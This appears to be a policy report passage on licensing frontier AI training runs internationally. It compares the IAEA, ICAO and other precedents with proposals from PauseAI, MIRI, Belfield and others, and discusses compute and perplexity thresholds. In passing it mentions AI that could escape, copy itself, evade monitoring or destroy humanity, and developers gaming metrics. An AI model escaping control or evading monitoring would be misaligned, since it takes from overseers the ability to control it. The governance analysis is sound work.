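The uranium-235 figures count only that isotope, the one that sustains a chain reaction. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of it. In power-plant fuel enriched to 4%, it takes nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium to provide 75 kg, and a state would still have to enrich that uranium much further before it could make a bomb.

The IAEA also considers how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Inspections of AI training runs would need similar deadlines, because a developer can finish a run in weeks or months.

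Critics argue that a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less than a significant quantity. Plutonium is also hard to measure precisely. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1%, its accounts could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen any. This is one reason inspectors also need cameras and seals. AI regulators may find compute easier to count than plutonium if chips keep reliable records, but the number of operations is a weaker guide to a model's danger than the amount of plutonium is to whether someone could build a bomb.

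If inspectors cannot resolve a discrepancy, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, can find a state in breach of its obligations. No Board member has a veto. The Board can cut off the Agency's assistance and report the state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Safeguards therefore serve mainly to warn other states, which have to decide how to respond.

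The IAEA gained its present powers slowly. When it opened in 1957, it could inspect only material and equipment that it had supplied or that states chose to place under its supervision. In the 1960s it developed standard rules for inspecting individual facilities. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, then required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors still spent most of their time at sites that states had declared.

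After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre that the IAEA had visited regularly. In 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that the Agency could ask for special inspections of undeclared sites, and told states to provide the designs of new facilities before building them. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model for a further agreement with each state. A state that accepts the protocol must report on activities such as uranium mining, some research that doesn't use nuclear material, and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and test the surroundings for traces of secret work.

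It took 40 years and a serious failure to produce the protocol, which is still voluntary. It is in force in about 140 states. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises do not have to accept full safeguards, although each has opened some civilian sites to inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, accept inspections only at particular facilities. An AI agreement that made the same exception for the countries with the most advanced programmes would exempt most of the training runs that worry people.

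### Civil aviation

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft can fly to almost any country without a new safety certificate at each border. The convention also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets common standards, but its members, not ICAO itself, certify aircraft, airlines and pilots.

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that cannot or will not comply must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. This process lets ICAO change technical rules without a new treaty. An AI licensing body would need to be able to change its compute threshold in the same way.

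The country where a manufacturer is based normally approves a new type of aircraft. The country where an airline registers an individual aircraft then certifies it as fit to fly. Other states must recognise that certificate if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. They often review new designs themselves, but rarely repeat all the work. Under a similar system for AI, Fennmark would get a certificate from its own regulator and could then offer its model elsewhere without starting again. The jurisdictional certification that Trager and colleagues propose follows this approach.

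Recognition depends on trust in foreign regulators, and ICAO has audited them since the 1990s. Its teams examine whether a country has adequate laws, enough trained inspectors and a working system for certifying airlines. ICAO publishes the results and can announce a "significant safety concern", but it cannot ground the country's aircraft. In 2015 it raised such a concern about Thailand's certification of airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. Thailand then re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017. The audit worked because other countries acted on it and Thailand needs foreign visitors. An audit would put less pressure on a country that depended little on foreign customers.

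Mutual recognition can also spread one regulator's mistake. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving part of the certification work to Boeing employees. Other regulators relied heavily on the American approval. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people, and investigators found that faulty flight-control software had contributed to both. China grounded the aircraft first, many other countries followed within days, and the United States acted after most of them.

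The other regulators could act quickly because each had kept control of its own airspace. An AI licensing system would need to preserve each regulator's right to withdraw recognition in an emergency, though that right would be less useful for open-weight models.

### Who can refuse

| System | Who gives permission? | What do states decide together? | Who checks? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
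| Seabed mining | The Authority's Council, for companies with a state sponsor | The mining rules and each contract | The Authority and the sponsoring state | A powerful non-party offers its own permits |
| Narcotic drugs | National authorities | Limits based on each country's estimated need | The Board, from governments' figures | Estimates can be far too high or too low |
| Chemical weapons | National governments, within the treaty's limits | A ban on weapons and a cap on the most dangerous chemicals | OPCW inspectors | Syria hid part of its programme, and no state has used challenge inspections |
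| Nuclear material | National regulators | Safeguards agreements and findings of a breach | IAEA inspectors | Iraq hid a weapons programme, and the nuclear powers are largely exempt |
| Civil aviation | National regulators | Minimum standards | ICAO audits regulators, who inspect companies | Many countries relied on a flawed American approval |

States usually keep the power to grant or refuse permission, while the international body sets a limit or standard and checks whether governments comply. The arrangement is partly practical, since governments already have the courts, police and regulators that deal with companies. It also means a government does not have to let foreign officials decide the future of one of its own firms.

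The Seabed Authority is the clear exception, though even there a company needs a state to sponsor it. The Security Council's permit systems for Iraq and Iran were also exceptions, and the Narcotics Control Board is a partial one because it can set a country's figure. No powerful state handed over control of an established industry on its own territory in any of these cases. The deep seabed belonged to nobody and had no mining industry, Iraq and Iran were under sanctions, and the Board usually has to step in only when a government has failed to provide its own figure. When seabed minerals became more valuable to the United States, it turned to its own permit system.

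Fennmark's training run would take place inside a country, in an existing data centre, and that country's government might consider the company a national asset. Judging by these precedents, the government would be more likely to accept an international limit applied by its own regulator than a foreign body's ruling on Fennmark's application. Such a limit can still be strict. States agreed in advance to the one-tonne cap on Schedule 1 chemicals, and no national regulator may waive it.

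## Proposals for an international AI authority

Most designs for an international AI authority borrow from the systems that already govern nuclear material, aviation or chemical weapons. In *International AI Institutions*, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new bodies and sorted them into seven models. Depending on the model, such a body would establish the scientific facts, build political agreement, coordinate national policies, enforce standards or restrictions, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or share the benefits of AI. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue already help establish the facts and build political agreement. Licensing would need a body that can enforce restrictions, and states have not created one for AI.

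Ho and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build agreement among experts, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to make advanced systems safer. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance, which they say can include issuing licences.

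These lists help show what a body is for, but not how a licence would work. That depends on who decides, what they decide about and whether they can refuse a licence.

### Approving or banning training runs

The most direct proposal for an international licence comes from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide halt to training the most powerful general models. PauseAI (2024) called for a treaty that every UN member would sign and for an agency similar to the IAEA. Developers would need the agency's approval before training a model above a certain size and again before deploying it.

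PauseAI gave one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as an example of a suitable size threshold. This is very low compared with even OpenAI's GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion in 2019, so the agency would receive applications from universities and small companies as well as from Fennmark. The agency could approve larger models, such as those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, only if someone could guarantee their safety. PauseAI accepts that this may never be possible, in which case nobody should ever train them. Requiring such a guarantee would in practice be close to a ban, since even regulators of aircraft and medicines approve products that still carry some risk.

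After three AI summits without a binding agreement, PauseAI (2025) wanted a faster treaty process that would involve both the United States and China but that no single country could veto. These conditions are hard to reconcile, because if a treaty cannot work without both countries, either can block it by staying out. PauseAI (2026) added a check on deployment that would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system even if it were safe. The coalition could also object to details such as the values the developers had given the system, so states would be judging its politics as well as its safety.

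#### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stop everyone from building it, possibly for decades, and the rule for each training run would depend on how much compute the run used.

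| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Ban |

The ban would start at 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect. Anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

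If Fennmark's training run would use 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit of 10^24, no inspector could approve it without a special exemption. The limit is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms will keep making models of a given size more capable.

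Fennmark might then plan a smaller run of 10^23 FLOP. Its government would report the run to the treaty's Coalition Technical Body, supply the code and an estimate of the compute, and give the body's staff supervised access to the training data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Each would have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. During the run, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

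This is a licence in the full sense, and two foreign governments would have to agree to it. The article on training does not limit the grounds on which an inspector may refuse. One government could therefore delay a rival's company for commercial reasons, a weakness the Iraq sanctions committee shared. The two governments could retaliate against each other, which might discourage abuse between them, but a company from a smaller country would have no such protection.

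The United States and China would also make up the treaty's Executive Council, though they could admit others. The Council would decide by consensus, appoint the head of the Technical Body and approve inspections of suspicious sites. Either member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. Ho and colleagues warned that an international standard-setter would struggle to keep up with AI. The draft addresses this problem by letting the head of the Technical Body change the compute limits immediately in an emergency. The change would last 30 days unless the Council extended it.

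Other states would have to follow the limits without a vote on the Council. A related draft treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives them more influence. Under *Article III*, a conference of all the parties would set policy, adopt the budget and elect the Executive Council. Under *Article IV*, the agency could deny a training run if a state did not give agency staff enough access to the data. This version looks fairer to smaller countries, but the United States and China would probably find it harder to accept.

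The compute limits would be of little use if states did not know where the chips were. Each state would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities and send the Technical Body a register of the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. A group would count as large if it had more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay under control until the Technical Body had certified their destruction.

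Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but a small company might have to move its chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. At the draft's assumed speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore get around the approval rule, but would need a very long time to break the ban.

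New chips would go straight from the factory into this system, and a factory that the Technical Body could not monitor would have to stop making them. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

#### The draft's cruxes

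As well as limiting computing, the draft treaty would control or ban research into much more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training becomes three times more efficient each year. If that continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. The treaty's supporters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the compute limits effective.

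They also acknowledge that the treaty would delay useful AI, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and give governments powers that they could abuse. They defend the treaty by arguing that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be intolerable. Whether the draft is reasonable depends heavily on the estimated chance of extinction. Someone who thinks it is one in a million, or that a shorter pause would give researchers enough time, would find the treaty far too demanding.

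States have sometimes accepted limits below their existing capabilities. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the main naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The precedent suggests that rivals can agree to such limits but may not keep to them for long, since Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

Timing is a further difficulty because the draft mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues say that states must stop before anyone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, states would also have to control the use of existing models, which would be much more intrusive. The Hugging Face incident was not a catastrophe, but agents based on existing models caused it, so a limit on future training would not have prevented it.

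The draft's supporters do not expect states to adopt it all at once. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and tell each other in advance about major training runs, before negotiating limits that each could verify. These early steps would be worthwhile even if the two countries never agreed to the ban. A country could leave the full treaty with 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

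The Existential Risk Observatory, a research and advocacy group, would allow training by default. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes the group's Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which states would pause AI if safety institutes decided that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. Fennmark could begin on 1 March unless the institutes had already called a pause. This would spare regulators thousands of applications, but it would require institutes that can detect danger without relying on developers for access.

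### An IAEA for AI

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular in mid-2023. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, recalls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General supported it, but that nobody had worked out a substantive plan. He proposes an International AI Agency with three jobs: developing safety standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and sharing the benefits of AI. Like the IAEA, it would encourage the technology as well as guard against its dangers.

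Under Belfield's plan, Fennmark would apply to its national regulator with a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, much as the operator of a nuclear plant does. The regulator could refuse. The international agency would check that regulators were applying the agreed standards, at first by remote monitoring and perhaps later by visiting data centres. Its main power would be over a country's future supply of hardware rather than over Fennmark's application, because the companion Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries without an agency-certified regime from importing advanced chips.

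Belfield expected an international AI agency to develop from existing bodies over years or decades. National safety institutes would test frontier models and agree on methods, AI summits would turn those methods into standards, and states would then begin to monitor compliance and try out inspections. The institutes have made some progress with joint testing. The summits have been less helpful because the later ones paid less attention to safety. If governments do not return to the subject, Belfield's plan will need another forum.

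Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a stronger version. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would create an agency to oversee both the training and the running of models. The hardware would report directly to the agency how much computation it had done. The agency and its members would agree on compute limits, which would then have legal force in each member state. Runs below the limit but above a lower threshold might also have to meet international standards. The real IAEA has no comparable power to limit what civilian nuclear plants do. But the agency would set limits rather than issue licences, so it would not have to judge Fennmark's particular plans.

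#### Three objections

Critics say that states agreed on the dangers of nuclear technology when the IAEA opened in 1957, but do not agree on those of AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already accept that frontier models could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious the threat is. Evidence has accumulated since Belfield's reply, but neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 call, which proposed only exploring a new institution. But states agreed on less in 1957 than critics suggest, and an AI agency could start with powers as modest as the early IAEA's.

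Another objection is that uranium is a physical material, while AI is software that people can copy and send anywhere. Belfield answers that only the finished model is intangible. Training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, and he estimates that a run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's and draw five gigawatts, enough for a city of a million people. The supply of equipment is also concentrated. Each of the dual-use nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

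This is a good answer for frontier training runs but not for what happens afterwards. An inspector who knows exactly how Fennmark trained its model cannot get the model back if someone steals it. Belfield also recognises that his plans would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train frontier models with far less compute or across many sites.

The third objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield disagrees. He says that it has 178 members and that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting breaches. Its record partly supports both sides, because inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme but the IAEA gained stronger powers as a result. The exemption for the recognised nuclear powers is a more worrying precedent for AI.

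Hatz also reports the criticism that a club of advanced states controlling the supply of chips could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries. Many plans try to address this by offering benefits in return. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that did not join. Poorer countries would have more reason to join if they were offered specific benefits, such as a guaranteed amount of computing time, and not just a promise of cooperation.

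### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would assess how countries regulate civilian AI and leave the regulation of companies to national authorities. They argue in GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that national rules are not enough because AI's risks, supply chains and products all cross borders. Their plan would use those trade links to put pressure on governments.

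Suppose Fennmark's data centre is in a country called Marovia. Marovian law requires a licence for large training runs, but the regulator has two employees and has never refused an application. The organisation's assessors decide that this system does not meet the international standard and withhold Marovia's certificate. They have no power over Fennmark, so its run can still begin on 1 March if the Marovian regulator approves it.

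In response, certified countries could stop exporting specialised AI chips to Marovia. The existing data centre would keep working, but its owner could not easily replace worn-out chips or expand. Fennmark would have to look elsewhere for its next, larger run.

Certified countries would also ban goods whose supply chains contain AI from Marovia. If a Marovian company used Fennmark's model to design car brakes, it could no longer sell them in those countries. A foreign carmaker that had been buying the brakes would need another supplier, or its own cars might fall under the ban. Marovian exporters with no interest in AI policy would have a strong reason to ask their government for a better regulator. Once Marovia had hired enough inspectors and shown that it could refuse an application, it could apply for certification again.

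A certified country might be tempted to keep trading with Marovia while others did not. Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export rules conditions of certification, so that such a country could lose its own certificate. Some evidence suggests that this kind of pressure works. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* observes that many states follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members. Thailand's response to its aviation audit is also encouraging.

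The import ban would be much harder to apply than a ban on unsafe aircraft. A customs officer can examine a brake but cannot tell which model helped to design it, so certified countries would have to rely on companies' records. Once most firms use AI for everyday work, the ban might cover almost everything Marovia exports. It would then resemble a general embargo, which other governments might impose on a small country but would hesitate to impose on the United States or China. Marovia could also avoid part of the system by calling a training run military, because the proposal covers only civilian AI.

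Belfield compares this approach with his own. An agency like the IAEA monitors individual projects and facilities, while the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would monitor countries. He sees this as a difference of degree. Governments would find certification easier to accept because it would not put foreign inspectors in laboratories, but other countries might take longer to discover that a national regulator had approved something dangerous.

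### A joint laboratory

Some proposals call for states to build advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which 12 European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of large experiments. CERN has no authority over other laboratories, and a similar laboratory for AI could not stop others from training their own systems.

Such a laboratory could still improve licensing. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues describe would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to develop ways to reduce the risks. A licensing authority could then draw on the project's methods and staff. The main problems Ho and colleagues see are that companies might not give the project enough access to their models, and that it might take safety researchers away from the companies building the most capable systems.

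Belfield's version would build frontier models itself. The United States, its allies and private companies would start with a pilot project, increase their investment if it went well and gradually bring in the remaining frontier projects. He expects that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training, and argues that a joint project would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. Agreements with adversaries would come last. China might see such a project much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to make an American lead permanent.

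The most ambitious proposals would give one international project a monopoly on advanced AI. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft text for a global moratorium, with principles taken from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The aim is to share the benefits of safe systems while holding back the most powerful ones until experts and policymakers are confident that they can be developed safely.

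An international monopoly on AI development would revive the central idea of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. As in that plan, inspectors would not have to judge intentions, but states would have to buy out or close an existing industry. The monopoly would also need supervision, because its member states would be regulating a laboratory they wanted to succeed, and no rival developer would be in a position to notice its mistakes.

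Scher and colleagues do not think a joint project would be safe now, because nobody knows how to align superintelligence with human values. But they list a globally monitored project as one possible condition for lifting the ban they propose. A joint laboratory might therefore be set up after a pause, though not instead of one.

Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a later stage, in which the world has built a single AGI and one agency governs it. The UN, the engineers' association IEEE and a coalition of governments and companies would support the agency, which would include mechanisms for democratic accountability and access. Bullock presents this as an ideal and acknowledges the danger of centralising so much power. The agency would mainly govern the use of an existing system, so the proposal does not show how states would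 stop others from training a competitor.

### What governments have asked for

Governments have been more cautious. Belfield reports that France's AI commission recommended a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). That report, whose contributors include Chinese research institutes and companies as well as foreign academics, favours a system centred on the United Nations.

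The Norwegian-Finnish initiative has the broadest declared support among recent calls for a new institution. Its text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before deployment, and enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

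The call proposes an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a set threshold, but it does not include licensing. Suppose tests showed that Fennmark's new model had crossed the threshold for cyberattack capability. The states at the meeting might urge Fennmark to delay the release, but the text would give them no power to prevent it. The meeting would also come after Fennmark had trained the model, unless evaluators had tested it during training. A fixed trigger for a meeting would still improve on the present arrangement, in which no one has a duty to convene governments.

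States would still have to agree on the thresholds. At the 2024 Seoul summit, governments said they planned to identify thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit the following year, but the Paris statement set none. The new call does not set any either, which probably made it easier to sign.

The 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. By 20 November 2026 the total had grown to 32 states and the Commission. They include the Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips, so the group has some influence over hardware. The call goes further than the UN's advisory body, which in 2024 did not think the case for a powerful AI agency had been made.

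The table compares the proposals, assuming that each was in force and that Fennmark wanted to begin a run of 10^26 FLOP on 1 March.

| Proposal | Who decides? | About what? | Can they refuse? | What happens on 1 March? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's agency | The agency, with a possible veto by a coalition of states over deployment | Large training runs and deployments | Yes | No run without a guarantee of safety |
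| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors | Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Yes, either of them can | No run, because it exceeds the ban |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | AI safety institutes | Whether the risks of AI have become unacceptable | Yes, by calling a general pause | The run begins unless a pause is in force |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | National regulators, under the agency's supervision | Each frontier training run | The regulators can | The run begins if Fennmark's regulator agrees |
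| Agency in *Keep the Future Human* | The agency and its member states | A compute limit for everyone | Not case by case | The run begins only if it is within the limit |
| International AI Organization, from Trager and colleagues | The organisation | Each country's regulation | It can refuse a country's certificate but not a company's licence | National law decides |
| CERN-like laboratory | Its member states | The laboratory's own research | No | The run begins |
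| MAGIC | Its member states | All development of the most advanced AI | Yes, everyone except the consortium | No run |
| Norwegian-Finnish call | Still open | Standards, verification and when to convene states | The call does not ask for this power | The run begins |

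## Deciding which AI systems need a licence and when to grant it

A licensing authority needs a rule that Fennmark can use to determine, before 1 March, whether its training run requires permission. Most laws and proposals use a compute threshold, because a developer can work out in advance how much compute a run will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the preamble to the EU AI Act relies on this reasoning, since large training runs take considerable planning and a developer should therefore know beforehand that its run will cross the threshold.

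### Counting the computation

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose Fennmark scaled its plan back to a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

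6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the parameters used. It also leaves out any training after the first stage.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in international proposals and separates those that would trigger a licence or monitoring from those that would trigger a ban. Fennmark's smaller run would be treated very differently under different rules.

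| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Effect on a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Fennmark must notify the Commission and manage systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | None |
| *Keep the Future Human* (proposal) | 10^25 for regulation, 10^27 for a ban | Fennmark needs a licence or must accept monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (proposal) | 10^25 for a ban | No run |

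The EU threshold is only a presumption. The Act's current text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, also lets the Commission classify a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception. An international authority would probably want the same flexibility, since any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

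People still disagree about where to set the compute threshold. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said that leading models use about 100 times as much compute and that the threshold could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Sacks may be right about the cost to small companies, but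 his figure of 100 times does not fit most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

### Why a fixed number ages

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP will take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP four years later (10^26 ÷ 3^4). A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have covered the original model but would miss the later one, which uses about an eighth of that amount.

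Threefold a year is near the bottom of current estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the rate at about 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each level of ability with the least compute. The table shows how each rate would reduce the compute needed for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

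| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Sixtyfold (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^18 |

A single H100 chip could perform the last of these amounts of computation in a few hours, so a sixtyfold rate probably cannot continue for four years. But even at a tenfold rate, a threshold would be badly out of date before most states had ratified a treaty.

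The estimates are weak because developers rarely publish their training compute and benchmarks soon become too easy to measure progress over a long period. Epoch AI finds evidence that some improvements save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. In one experiment, an older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as a modern one at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds at larger scales, developers with few chips gain less from new methods than the averages suggest.

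Regulators also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the EU threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite calls from experts and governments. An authority that wanted to license only frontier models would raise the threshold as training runs grew. One that wanted to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability would have to lower it and handle more and more applications.

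Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold, using broad tests of ability as a guide. If a score that once took 10^26 FLOP now took 2 × 10^25, for example, the panel could lower the threshold fivefold, and perhaps further as a margin for error. The panel would need to know how much compute each model had used, which companies usually keep secret but would disclose for any model they applied to license.

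### Improvements after the first stage of training

A compute threshold works best when most of a model's ability comes from pre-training. Developers now get much of it later, through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards good results. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than to pre-train its predecessor. Fine-tuning can also make a model more capable, and it typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The EU threshold counts all of a model's training compute, which helps account for long reinforcement learning, but a small adjustment adds little to the total even when it is effective.

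Users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computation for each answer, so that it reasons for longer or produces many answers and selects the best. This does not add to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the laws and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model. Fennmark could therefore train a model just below the threshold, then give it enough computation per answer to match a model that needed a licence.

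In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a set figure until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity improves with better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit based on it would go out of date more slowly than one based on compute alone.

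It, too, misses later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, points out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to figures from that reply reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 are almost level on pre-training, at about 0.904 and 0.902 (lower is better), yet o3 scores 149 on an index of capabilities and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 did better than both in pre-training, at 0.876, but scores 137 on the index. A limit on pre-training alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

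Kaplan also expects developers to manipulate the measure. He prefers a mix of capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, external auditors working inside companies, and checks on how much AI is speeding up AI research. This mix would be more accurate, but states would have many more details to negotiate and dispute.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do rather than on these proxies. States might require a licence for any model that can copy itself to other computers without help, or carry out a cyberattack of a certain difficulty. Finke thinks such rules could capture the risk more directly than compute thresholds do, but notes that nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

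They are also circular, because evaluators can test an ability only once the model, or an early version of it, exists. If the rule requires permission before anyone creates a model that can attack power grids, Fennmark may not know whether it needs permission until it has created one. By then the model could already escape, or people who would misuse it could get hold of it.

Forecasts offer a partial solution. In April 2026 an EU taskforce discussed asking developers to estimate when their future systems might exceed the highest tier of risk, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. Developers can predict a system's average performance fairly well, but its particular abilities are harder to predict. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity, a measure of how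 well a model predicts text, and does not know which will come next.

### Licences in stages

An authority could combine the two kinds of threshold, using planned compute to decide whether Fennmark has to apply and tests of ability to decide how far it may go. Each stage would need its own permission, so the authority would not have to predict everything on 1 March.

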